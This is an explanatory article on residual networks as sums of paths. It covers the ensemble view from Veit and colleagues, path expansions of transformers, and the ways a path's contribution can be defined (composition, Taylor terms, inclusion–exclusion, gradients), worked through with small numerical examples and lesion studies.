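# Residual networks as sums of paths: the ensemble view, transformer path expansion, and when a sum of paths explains a network

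## What is a residual network, and what is a path through one?

A residual network is a neural network made of a chain of units, each of which adds its output to its own input and passes the sum to the next. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the design under that name in 2015 for recognizing images, and most large language models now use it or a close variant. Because each unit only adds to its input, a signal can go through the unit or around it, so a network with many units contains a very large number of paths from input to output. Researchers have used this fact to explain why very deep networks can be trained and to break language models into pieces small enough to study. Both uses depend on how much a list of paths explains about the network.

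### Blocks and skip connections

A neural network turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. In a plain stacked network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it:

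yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Here y₀ is the input and fᵢ is the i-th layer. Three such layers give y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))). This network has only one route from input to output, so f₃ cannot use anything that f₂ discards.

A residual network adds one term:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

A block is the unit that performs this step, and the skip connection is the route that carries yᵢ₋₁ past fᵢ unchanged. The function fᵢ usually consists of several layers. It has to supply only the difference between the block's input and the desired output, and this difference is the "residual" that gives the network its name.

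The extra term answered a practical problem. By 2015 it was clear that deeper networks could do better than shallow ones, but past a certain depth they became hard to train. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, trained plain networks of 10 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits and found that the results got much worse as layers were added. Their remedy was a gated skip connection:

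y = f(x)·t(x) + x·(1 − t(x))

The learned gate t(x), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of the output comes from the layer and how much is the input carried forward. Networks with these gates showed no such decline up to 100 layers.

Later that year He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates. They compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and the deeper network had the higher error, 28.54% against 27.94%. It also had the higher error on the training images, so the cause was not overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones. A 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one and pass the input unchanged through its remaining layers, but training evidently failed to find that solution. Skip connections make it easy to reach,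 because a block passes its input through once its weights shrink to zero. The 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.03%, and its 18-layer counterpart 27.88%. The skip connections in this comparison added no weights, so the gain did not come from a larger model.

A residual network has the same set of paths as a highway network with every gate fixed at one half, but the signals along those paths differ a good deal. A gate of one half also halves the skip connection, so after 54 blocks the original input has shrunk by a factor of 2⁵⁴. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained almost exactly this network, with both branches scaled by one half, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Its error was 12.35%, against 6.61% for the ordinary residual network. Residual networks are commonly described as highway networks of this kind,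 including in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016), which introduced the path view, but the description is wrong if taken literally.

The same 2016 paper also cleaned up the block. The first residual networks applied a ReLU after the addition, so the skip connection did not quite carry its input unchanged. Moving that function inside fᵢ made the block equation exact, apart from the few blocks that change the size of the image representation, and it lowered the error of a 164-layer network from 5.93% to 5.46%. With clean skip connections, the output of n blocks is a running total:

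yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁)

In work on language models, the usual name for this running total, at whatever depth one looks at it, is the residual stream.

### Unraveling a three-block network

The running total has one term per block, plus one for the input. To get from blocks to paths, Veit and colleagues substituted the block equation into itself until only y₀ was left. For three blocks, the steps are:

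y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ appears eight times in the last line: once alone, once in the f₁ term, twice in the f₂ term and four times in the f₃ term. Each appearance is the start of one path, and the functions that enclose it, read from the inside out, show which blocks the path enters. For example, where f₁(y₀) sits directly inside f₃, the path enters the first block, skips the second and enters the third.

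We can therefore write a path as a binary code with one digit per block, 1 if the path enters the block and 0 if it skips it. The path just described is 101. Its path length, the number of blocks it enters, is 2.

| Code | Blocks entered | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0 |
| 100 | first | 1 |
| 010 | second | 1 |
| 001 | third | 1 |
| 110 | first and second | 2 |
| 101 | first and third | 2 |
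| 011 | second and third | 2 |
| 111 | all three | 3 |

A fourth block would double the number of paths, because every existing path would split into one that skips the new block and one that enters it. In general, n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Drawing the network as a tree with a separate branch for every path gives what Veit and colleagues call the unraveled view.

The tree contains four copies of f₁, two of f₂ and one of f₃. All copies of a block share the same weights, so the eight paths are eight arrangements of the same three blocks, not eight separately built networks. The single f₃ receives the sum of what arrives by four different routes. If f₃ is nonlinear, applying it to this sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each of the four inputs separately and adding the results, so the eight paths do not necessarily make eight separate contributions to the output.

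Veit and colleagues point out that one can also unravel a plain network, neuron by neuron, into paths that pick one neuron from each layer. Those paths all have the same length, whereas the paths in a residual network range in length from zero to n and go through different sets of blocks.

### The transformer as a residual network

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. Given text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it predicts the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in terms of the residual stream.

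The first step is the embedding, a table that supplies a vector for each token. Each position in the text has its own residual stream, which starts as the vector for the token there. Two kinds of block then alternate. An attention block has several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of the vectors there (after multiplying by learned matrices), and adds the result to the position's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so a path from an earlier word to the prediction for the current position has to pass through at least one attention block.

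An unembedding matrix converts the final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) brought path analysis to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing of its own but carries what earlier blocks have added to later blocks. They also show that the output of an attention block is the sum of the outputs of its heads, so one can split a path through the block into one path per head. They use "residual block" for an attention layer together with the MLP that follows it, but each has its own skip connection, so the two count as separate blocks in the equation above. GPT-3, with 96 layers, therefore has 192 blocks.

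Normalization is the remaining part, and it causes trouble later on. It keeps the numbers in the stream at a workable size. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), normalization came after the addition, directly on the stream, much as the first residual networks had a ReLU there. Modern models put it at the entrance to each block, which leaves the skip connection clean:

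x → x + attention(norm(x)), then x → x + MLP(norm(x))

The divisor still depends on the whole stream, though, and so on everything that earlier blocks have added.

Some of the newest models depart from plain addition. *GHC* (2026), a paper on one such departure, still describes the ordinary residual connection as the backbone of modern language models, and Raschka (2026), in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, likewise finds the basic recipe intact under a growing number of modifications. One modification, hyper-connections, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, gives an update that reads, in the notation used above:

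Xᵢ = BᵢXᵢ₋₁ + Cᵢfᵢ(AᵢXᵢ₋₁)

X holds all the streams. A combines them into one input for the block, C distributes the block's output among them, and B mixes the streams. Because of B, the skip connection no longer carries its input unchanged. The mixing may not be essential. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model without it averaged 55.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with DeepSeek's form of mixing and 52.4 for the ordinary residual design. Without B, the state is again a running total of block outputs.

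A second modification, Attention Residuals, is part of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi (2026). *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula, in which the input to each layer is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, whereas the ordinary stream counts each of them equally. Under both modifications one can still list the paths, but each path now has weights that the model computes for every input, so results for the plain equation may not apply.

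### Ensembles and ablations

An ensemble, in the ordinary sense, is a group of models whose outputs are averaged or put to a vote. A Microsoft team won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an ensemble of several residual networks. Its top-five error was 3.57%, meaning the correct label was missing from the ensemble's top five guesses for 3.57% of images.

Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. Suppose three classifiers are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they all fail on the same images, the vote is no better than a single classifier. Independence also makes an ensemble robust, since removing one member out of many barely changes the average. Veit and colleagues treat it as characteristic of an ensemble that performance changes smoothly with the number of members, and that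 each additional member helps less than the one before. They grant that residual networks are not ensembles in the strict sense. The paths share blocks, and training adjusts all of them together.

Ablation is the usual way to measure how much a part matters. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, defines it as removing or disabling a part and observing how the behavior changes. In a residual network, the simplest version sets the output of one block to zero, which leaves yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. The skip connection remains, and so does every path with a 0 in that position of its code, which is four of the eight paths in the three-block example. A plain network has only one path, and the same operation cuts it. Veit and colleagues tested their ensemble claim by deleting blocks this way.

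The result of removing a block depends on what replaces its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. If performance drops, the model may have needed the block's contribution, or later blocks may be receiving inputs unlike any in training. Mean ablation substitutes the block's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its output on a different, deliberately altered input. Both keep the replacement closer to values the block actually produces, but they test whether the model needs what the block computed for this particular input, rather than whether it needs the block at all.

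### Two claims

The phrase "residual networks are ensembles of paths" combines two claims that need different kinds of support. The first is that a residual network can be rewritten as a collection of paths. This follows algebraically from the addition in the block equation, so it holds for networks with random weights as well as trained ones, but it doesn't establish how far the output can be divided into a separate amount for each path. The second is that the paths act independently, so that each contributes something useful whether or not the others are present. That depends on what the network has learned, and only experiments can settle it.

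The second claim can fail even when the first holds perfectly. For example, a network might have two blocks, the second of which outputs zero unless the first has added a particular vector to the stream. All four paths exist, each with its code, but ablating the first block also removes the second block's contribution. If the blocks were independent voters, removing one would leave the other's vote unchanged.

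## When does a network's output equal the sum of its paths?

A residual network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and researchers have defined a path's contribution to the output in several ways. When every block is linear, these definitions agree and the contributions add up to the output. Real networks have nonlinear blocks, so the definitions give different contributions, and under some definitions the contributions do not add up to the output.

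Two blocks and a single number are enough to show the disagreement. Take the input x = 1 and the blocks

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x²

The first block adds 1 to the input, so the stream becomes y₁ = 1 + 1 = 2. The second block adds 2² = 4, so the output is y₂ = 2 + 4 = 6. The problem is how to divide the 6 among the four paths, coded 00, 10, 01 and 11.

### Linear blocks

A linear function gives the same result whether one adds two inputs first or applies the function to each and adds afterwards: f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Multiplication by a matrix has this property. A block that multiplies by a matrix A turns x into x + Ax, or (I + A)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Two such blocks in a row give

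(I + A₂)(I + A₁)x = x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x

Each of the four terms belongs to one path and contains only the matrices on that path. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the general case, in which L linear blocks give 2ᴸ terms, one for each subset of the blocks. Every term is a single matrix from input to logits, so one can compare paths by the size of their matrices without choosing an input.

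Replacing f₂(x) = x² with f₂(x) = 2x makes the example linear. The output is still 6, because both functions map 2 to 4. The four paths now have unambiguous contributions of 1, 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 6.

Even an added constant breaks this. Many layers multiply by a matrix and then add a fixed vector, the bias. With f₂(x) = 2x + 1, applying f₂ to the sum 1 + 1 gives 5, while applying it to each 1 separately and adding the results gives 6, because the constant is counted twice. Treating each bias as the start of its own path fixes this, but there is no such fix for nonlinear functions.

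### Nonlinear blocks

For any two blocks, linear or not, substitution gives

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

If f₂ is nonlinear, the last term cannot be split into f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)) to give each path its own term. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016) raised this objection in *Wider or Deeper*, the same year that Veit and colleagues published the path view. In the example, f₂(1 + 1) is 4, but f₂(1) + f₂(1) is 2. Treating each path as a separate chain of blocks gives four contributions of 1, for a total of 4, but the network's output is 6.

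Like squaring, the ReLU does not generally give the same result when applied to a sum as when applied to each term separately. ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. Transformers add a further mismatch because each block normalizes its input before using it. If f₁ adds only a small vector to the stream, f₂ applied to that vector alone first scales it up to the usual size. As a result, f₂(f₁(x)) can be about as large as f₂ applied to the whole stream, even when f₁ contributed little to the stream.

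Wu and colleagues concluded that a residual network is an ensemble whose size grows linearly with depth. Their two-block network has three members, the three terms of the equation above, and a network of n blocks has n + 1. They equate the unraveled view with the four-term sum, which is a little unfair to Veit and colleagues, whose formula stops at the nested form and never splits a block's input. The unraveled tree represents the network exactly, as long as one does not treat its 2ⁿ branches as terms in a sum.

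The mistake is easy to make. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed to analyze transformers by writing an attention block followed by an MLP block as

(MLP + Id) ∘ (Att + Id) = MLP ∘ Att + MLP + Att + Id

where Id is the skip connection and ∘ means "applied after". The post extended this to one large sum over all chains of attention heads and MLPs in a model. One commenter first took the sum for a decomposition already in use, then reread the post and pointed out that it fails because the MLP is nonlinear. The post's author agreed, and noted that the same goes for attention.

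The author also asked what use the unraveled view has if the output isn't a sum over the paths. The commenter replied that an experimenter can still intervene on the tree by changing what arrives along one branch, leaving the others alone, and observing the output. This shows whether the branch matters for some behavior without assigning it a share of the logits. The author was not fully satisfied, because members of an ensemble should be independent, and here removing one path can change what an overlapping path computes.

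### One term per block

With clean skip connections, the running total exactly equals the input plus the outputs of all the blocks, even when the blocks are nonlinear. In the example, these terms are 1, 1 and 4.

This sum is the basis of direct logit attribution, a common way to study language models. Because the unembedding matrix is linear, researchers can apply it to each block's output separately to see how much each block raised or lowered the score of a token such as "Paris". The final normalization is not linear, because its divisor depends on all the terms together. Researchers usually keep the divisor at the value it had when the model ran, which makes the last step linear for that input.

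The method attributes to each block only what that block wrote, not its effect on what other blocks wrote. In the example, the first block's term is 1, but deleting the block lowers the output by 4, from 6 to 1 + 1² = 2. The other 3 comes from the second block, which writes 1² = 1 instead of 2² = 4 because its input falls from 2 to 1.

The two measures can disagree even more sharply. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al.) studies a four-layer transformer in which some attention heads consistently remove what earlier heads have written, apparently to free space in the stream. Suppose an early head adds 3 to a token's logit, and a later head reads this and adds −3. Direct logit attribution lists one head as strongly promoting the token and the other as strongly suppressing it. But if the erasure is complete, deleting the early head leaves the logit unchanged,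 because the later head then has nothing to erase. The sum is still correct, but reading it as a list of causes would be misleading.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University website, objects more generally to the way researchers often call the residual stream linear and treat this as support for steering a model by adding a vector to the stream. The stream is indeed the sum of all block outputs so far. But if one adds a vector partway through, every later block receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so the later terms in the sum change too. In the two-block example, adding 1 to the stream after the first block makes it 3, and the output becomes 3 + 9 = 12. If the stream were linear, the extra 1 would carry through unchanged and the output would be 7.

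The note adds that a plain network is linear in the same sense, because its state is also a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. This is a sound warning about predicting interventions, but it understates how useful the sum is as an inventory of contributions. The sum has one nonzero term for a plain network and 193 for a 192-block transformer, and finding that a handful of those 193 account for most of a logit at least gives researchers a place to start looking.

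### Paths of the gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. Training relies on gradients to decide how to adjust each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient through several blocks in a row is the product of their slopes, and the slope of a block that outputs y + f(y) is 1 + f′(y). In the example, f₁ has slope 1 everywhere, and f₂ has slope 2 × 2 = 4 at the value 2 that it receives. The gradient is

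(1 + 4)(1 + 1) = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10

One can check this directly. The network computes 2x + 4x², whose slope at x = 1 is 2 + 8 = 10.

When the stream is a vector, the slope becomes a matrix Jᵢ, the Jacobian, which lists how each entry of the block's output responds to each entry of its input. The gradient is the product of the factors I + Jᵢ, one per block, and it multiplies out into 2ⁿ terms just as a linear network does. Taking the derivative replaces each block with its best linear approximation at the input that block received, so the gradient splits into paths even when the output doesn't.

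Veit and colleagues used this to isolate one path. They ran a batch of images through the whole network as usual. In the backward pass, they picked k blocks at random and sent the gradient only through fᵢ in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. The gradient that reached the input was one of the 2ⁿ terms.

Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that the number of paths in Veit and colleagues' forward expansion grows linearly with depth, while the number in the gradient grows exponentially. Veit and colleagues count 2ⁿ paths in both directions. Both counts are right because they count different things. The unraveled tree has 2ⁿ branches, the output is a sum of n + 1 terms, and the gradient is a sum of 2ⁿ terms.

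*Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) shows that the gradient of a small network with one skip connection has two terms, one for the skip and one for the route through the layers. It presents this as a formal version of the idea that residual networks behave like ensembles of paths. This does formalize the additivity of gradients, but the terms are still far from independent. Both 4s in the example contain the slope of f₂, so both would disappear if that slope were 0. The slope also depends on the first block. Path 01 skips that block, but its term is 4 only because the input to f₂ is 2. Without the first block, the input would be 1 and the slope would be 2.

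The gradient also does not divide up the output, which is 6, not 10. In a linear network, the gradient times the input equals the output, term by term. In a nonlinear network, a path's share of the gradient measures how much of the effect of a small input change passes through that path, and its share of the output may be quite different.

The gradient through n blocks has 2ⁿ terms, too many to inspect one at a time when n is large. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) sorts them into four groups. It replaces the later blocks of a transformer with their linear approximations and measures how sensitive the output is to a change in the stream. It then repeats the measurement with the attention blocks' contributions to that change set to zero, with the MLP blocks' contributions set to zero, and with both set to zero. Subtracting these results from one another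 separates the part of the effect that bypasses all these blocks from the parts that go through attention only, through MLPs only, and through at least one of each, in either order. This takes four measurements instead of 2ⁿ, but it doesn't distinguish the paths within a group.

### Taylor terms and the remainder

Slopes can also approximate the output itself. The second block receives y₀ + f₁(y₀), and a first-order Taylor expansion estimates its response from its value and slope at y₀:

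f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) ≈ f₂(y₀) + f₂′(y₀)f₁(y₀)

In the example this is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Path 01 contributes 1 and path 11 contributes 2, so the total over all four paths is 5. The remainder, the part of the output that the path terms leave out, is 1.

In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) build a general expansion of residual networks from terms of this kind. They stress that the two-block term differs from the plain composition f₂(f₁(x)), in which f₂ receives only the output of f₁. The Taylor term measures the first-order change in f₂'s output when f₁(x) is added to its input x. This is closer to what happens inside the network, where f₂ receives x + f₁(x).

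The next term in the expansion, which uses the second derivative, is exactly 1 in the example and removes the remainder. This term uses the output of f₁ twice, because f₂ squares that output, although path 11 enters the first block only once. Higher-order Taylor terms therefore don't correspond to paths in any simple way, and Dherin and Munn describe them as much harder to interpret.

Adding higher-order terms does not always help, either. At an input of 3, a ReLU has slope 1 and its higher derivatives are all zero. If another block lowers that input by 5, a Taylor expansion of first or higher order predicts −2, but the true output is 0. Chen and colleagues, who work with jets (truncated Taylor expansions treated as functions), assume smooth blocks and still warn that the remainder may not vanish as the order grows. They add that one network has many different expansions. In the two-block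 example, we can instead expand f₂ around 2, the input it receives. Its slope there is 4, so path 11 contributes 4, and the contribution of path 01, which goes through the second block alone, drops to 4 − 4 = 0. The total is then 6, with no remainder.

### Inclusion–exclusion terms

It is possible to give every path a term and have the terms add up exactly, whatever the blocks are. The method is to run the network with some of its blocks switched off and compare the results. Write Fˢ for the output when only the blocks in a set S are active and the skip connection carries the stream past all the others. For the example there are four such runs:

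- no blocks: 1
- first block only: 1 + 1 = 2
- second block only: 1 + 1² = 2
- both blocks: 6

The interaction term of a set T is the part of the output that appears only when all the blocks in T act together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, define it for the layers of a transformer as

U_T = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) Fˢ, summed over all subsets S of T

where |T| is the number of blocks in T. For the two blocks of the example, it is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. One takes the result with both blocks, subtracts the result with each block alone, and adds back the bare input, which has now been subtracted once too often. The single-block terms are 2 − 1 = 1 each, and the empty set contributes the input, 1. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6.

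For two blocks, the formula reduces to f₂(x + f₁(x)) − f₂(x), the change in the second block's output when the first is present. Here that is 4 − 1 = 3. Kim and Lim show that the interaction term for larger sets also consists of differences in the last block's output. A three-block term is zero if the third block's output doesn't depend on the other two blocks. It is also zero if each of them changes the third block's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the other, because the two-block terms already contain those changes.

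Interaction terms can easily outgrow the other terms. If a third block, also f₃(x) = x², follows the first two, the stream goes from 6 to 6 + 36 = 42. The input and each single block contribute 1, each of the three pairs contributes 3, and the remaining 29 comes from all three blocks together. Under plain composition, each of the eight paths would contribute 1. Repeated squaring exaggerates the effect.

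The interaction terms add up to the network's output because of an identity that isn't specific to neural networks. In their sum, the output Fˢ of a subset S appears once for every set T that contains S, with a sign that alternates with the size of T. If S leaves out m blocks, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵐ, which is 0 unless m = 0, so only the output with all blocks active remains. Mathematicians call this operation Möbius inversion. In game theory the terms are known as Harsanyi dividends, and they measure what a coalition of players can earn beyond what its smaller coalitions could.

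The argument works for any system whose parts one can switch on and off, so an exact sum is not evidence that the paths are real units of the network's computation. But the sizes of the individual terms are informative, and later work has measured them.

This method needs 2ᵏ runs for a set of k blocks, so Kim and Lim apply it to at most six neighboring layers, which takes 64 runs. All 192 blocks of GPT-3 would need about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Most of these runs also share a weakness with zero ablation. Later blocks receive inputs unlike those in normal use, and their reactions to those inputs are included in the interaction terms.

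The terms also depend on how a block is switched off. Under mean ablation, if the first block's average output is 1, switching it off for this input changes nothing, so its own term and its interaction with the second block are both 0.

A subnetwork's output Fˢ is not the contribution of a path. *Do ResNets Route?* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked this on two ImageNet classifiers. It ran ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, with all 256 combinations of active blocks on 10,000 images, and ResNet-34, which has sixteen, with all 65,536 combinations on 1,000 images. Adding up the subnetwork outputs gave logits about 79 times too large for ResNet-18 and almost 19,000 times too large for ResNet-34. Averaging ResNet-18's outputs brought the size down, but the average picked the same top class as the full network for only 0.6% of images, and rescaling the logits hardly reduced the error. The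 interaction terms, computed from the same runs, summed to the logits of both networks up to rounding error, even though these models have a ReLU after each addition and so do not follow the simple block equation exactly.

The plain sum would also fail in a linear network, so its failure is weaker evidence against the path view than it looks. With f₂(x) = 2x, the four subnetworks give 1, 2, 3 and 6, which sum to 12, twice the network's output. Each larger subnetwork's output already includes the terms from the smaller subnetworks inside it, so adding the outputs counts those terms repeatedly. Yan and colleagues rule out treating a network with some blocks deleted as a single isolated path.

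### Four values for one path

The table gives each path's contribution for input 1 under the definitions above. The last column is for the linear version, f₂(x) = 2x, where the definitions all give the same values.

| Path | Plain composition | First-order Taylor | Inclusion–exclusion | Gradient | Linear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
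| 11 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The output is 6 in both versions, so plain composition leaves a remainder of 2 and the Taylor terms leave a remainder of 1. The gradient column adds up to the slope rather than the output.

For a nonlinear network, a statement such as "the path through both blocks contributes 3" is therefore incomplete without the definition of contribution being used. Inclusion–exclusion gives an exact total, but it does so by assigning whatever the simpler paths cannot account for to the terms for larger sets of blocks. The Taylor terms take less computation and describe the response to a small perturbation, but they leave a remainder that one has to check. Plain composition has little advantage beyond being easy to write down.

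The differences also depend on how much each block changes the stream. If both blocks of the example write only a tenth of what they did, the output is 1.1 + 0.1 × 1.1² = 1.221, and path 11 contributes 0.020 by the Taylor definition and 0.021 by inclusion–exclusion. Yan and colleagues prove a related result for smooth networks: when all the blocks are scaled down by a common factor λ, an interaction among k blocks shrinks at least as fast as λᵏ. So if the blocks are small enough, the terms for large sets of blocks become very small, and the first few Taylor terms give nearly the whole output. Plain composition does not improve in the same way. It gives path 11 a contribution of 0.001, about 20 times too small, because it still feeds the second block 0.1 when the real input is 1.1.

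## Do the paths of an image-recognition network behave like an ensemble?

Veit and colleagues ran three lesion studies to find out whether the paths of a trained residual network depend on one another. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage one part of a brain and observe what changes. Veit and colleagues damaged their networks only after training and used no training method that might have prepared the networks for the damage.

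### Three lesion studies

Veit and colleagues mainly studied a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. They gave all its layers the same number of channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together when one was removed. They also deleted blocks from a 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet.

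The first study deleted one block at a time from a residual network, keeping the block's skip connection, and one layer at a time from a VGG network. Each deletion changes the input of every later layer, so both networks were expected to break. Removing any single layer from the VGG network left it no better than chance, which is 90% error for ten classes. Most deletions made no noticeable difference to the residual network. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which halve the height and width of the image representation. Deleting one of these raised the error modestly on CIFAR-10, and they were also the sensitive blocks on ImageNet.

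The second study deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once, and the error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand (the paper mistakenly gives one in a million). The error was then around 20%, up from 6.1% in the intact network, though Veit and colleagues call this a slight drop in performance. They saw a severe drop after twenty deletions.

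In the third study, they swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving out the downsampling blocks and any pair whose sizes did not match. They measured the disorder with the Kendall tau coefficient, which is 1 for the original order, −1 for the exact reverse, and 0 when half of all pairs of blocks are in reversed order. The error again rose smoothly with the disorder. This surprised them, because swapping creates paths that the network never used in training.

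Veit and colleagues also repeated the single deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, a method that skips a random subset of blocks for each batch of images. This network tolerated deletions only slightly better, mostly deletions of downsampling blocks, although skipping blocks during training might be expected to make them less dependent on each other. They concluded that ordinary training already produces blocks that hardly depend on one another.

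"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" infers ensemble behavior from how the error changes when blocks are deleted. Deleting k of a network's n blocks leaves 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ paths intact, and the error rises smoothly as that number falls, as it would in an ensemble losing members. The observation is sound, but many systems that are not ensembles also get worse smoothly.

### Problems with counting paths as members

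Taken literally, the number of paths predicts that the network should survive more deletions than it does. Each additional member helps an ensemble less, so a vote among 2⁵⁴ equal and independent members should be practically as good with only 2³⁴ (17 billion). Yet the network has largely failed after twenty deletions, when 2³⁴ paths remain. A reasonable reply is that the paths are not equal, and that deletions remove a larger share of the long ones than of the short ones, but this means that the number of paths does not explain the result.

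A second difficulty is that blocks, unlike independent voters, affect each other. Removing a block changes the input to every later block, so the surviving paths no longer carry the same signals as in the intact network. Veit and colleagues measured the final error, which combines the loss of the block's own contribution with the resulting changes in later blocks' outputs, so their results cannot show how large either effect is.

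Dherin and Munn present their expansion as a proof of the ensemble view, but they concede that the analogy is inexact because the paths share weights. Their experiments also complicate the view slightly. Multiplying every block's output by 1/n turns the terms that each pass through one block into an average over n models, which is about as close to a literal ensemble as a residual network gets. Networks scaled this way trained stably without normalization but were less accurate than normalized ones. Scaling by 1/√n, which doesn't produce an average, recovered much or all of the lost accuracy.

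### Refinement instead of voting

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that the ensemble view does not explain how a block trained on the output of all its predecessors can still work when one of them is missing. They proposed an explanation based on the network's stages. An image-recognition network of this type has a few stages. The representation keeps its size within a stage, and between stages it usually shrinks in height and width and gains channels. On their account, all the blocks in a stage work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of them, and the later blocks improve it. A block whose predecessor is missing therefore receives a slightly worse estimate of familiar features, which it can still improve.

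This account predicts that deleting the first block of a stage, or a layer that changes the size of the representation, should do more harm than deleting a later block. The downsampling exceptions fit this prediction. The account also predicts that reordering blocks should do little harm within a stage and much more across stages. The available experiment tests only reordering within a stage, because Veit and colleagues could not swap blocks of different sizes.

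Greff and colleagues also tested the idea directly. If aₖ is a feature's value after block k and A is the value toward which the stage is converging, then aₖ − A should average zero over many images. In a 50-layer residual network, over 5,000 ImageNet images, the difference averaged close to zero in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth stage underestimated A. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it seems, because A is unknown and the natural stand-in for it is the stage's last output. A running total usually gets closer to its final value as fewer terms remain, whatever the terms are.

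Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. Training minimizes a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's predictions are. To first order, a block that adds f(y) to the stream changes the loss by

f(y) · ∂L/∂y

where ∂L/∂y is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream at that point. Training therefore favors blocks whose output points against this gradient. Each block then performs something like a step of gradient descent, except that it adjusts the representation of one image rather than the network's weights.

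On CIFAR-10, the cosine between block output and gradient was negative for all blocks, and in deeper networks it was more strongly negative for the later ones. For the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1, where −1 would be a step directly opposite the gradient. That is larger in size than the 0.016 or so, positive or negative, that a random direction would typically give in 4,096 dimensions, but it means that only about 1% of the output's squared length lies along the gradient.

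Jastrzębski and colleagues propose that early blocks can build new features, so deleting one may be disastrous, while late blocks refine those features through small, similar corrections. Late blocks should therefore tolerate both deletion and reordering.

### Why small updates would be enough

Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, explained the lesion results with a weaker assumption. They treat the network as an approximate solution of a differential equation, which specifies how fast something changes at each moment. The simplest way to solve one numerically is to compute the rate of change, take a short step in that direction, and repeat. With step size h, this gives

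yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + hF(yᵢ₋₁)

which is the block equation with f = hF. Deleting a block skips one step, and the immediate effect on the stream is the loss of that block's own output. If the output is small and later blocks don't amplify the difference, the damage is small too.

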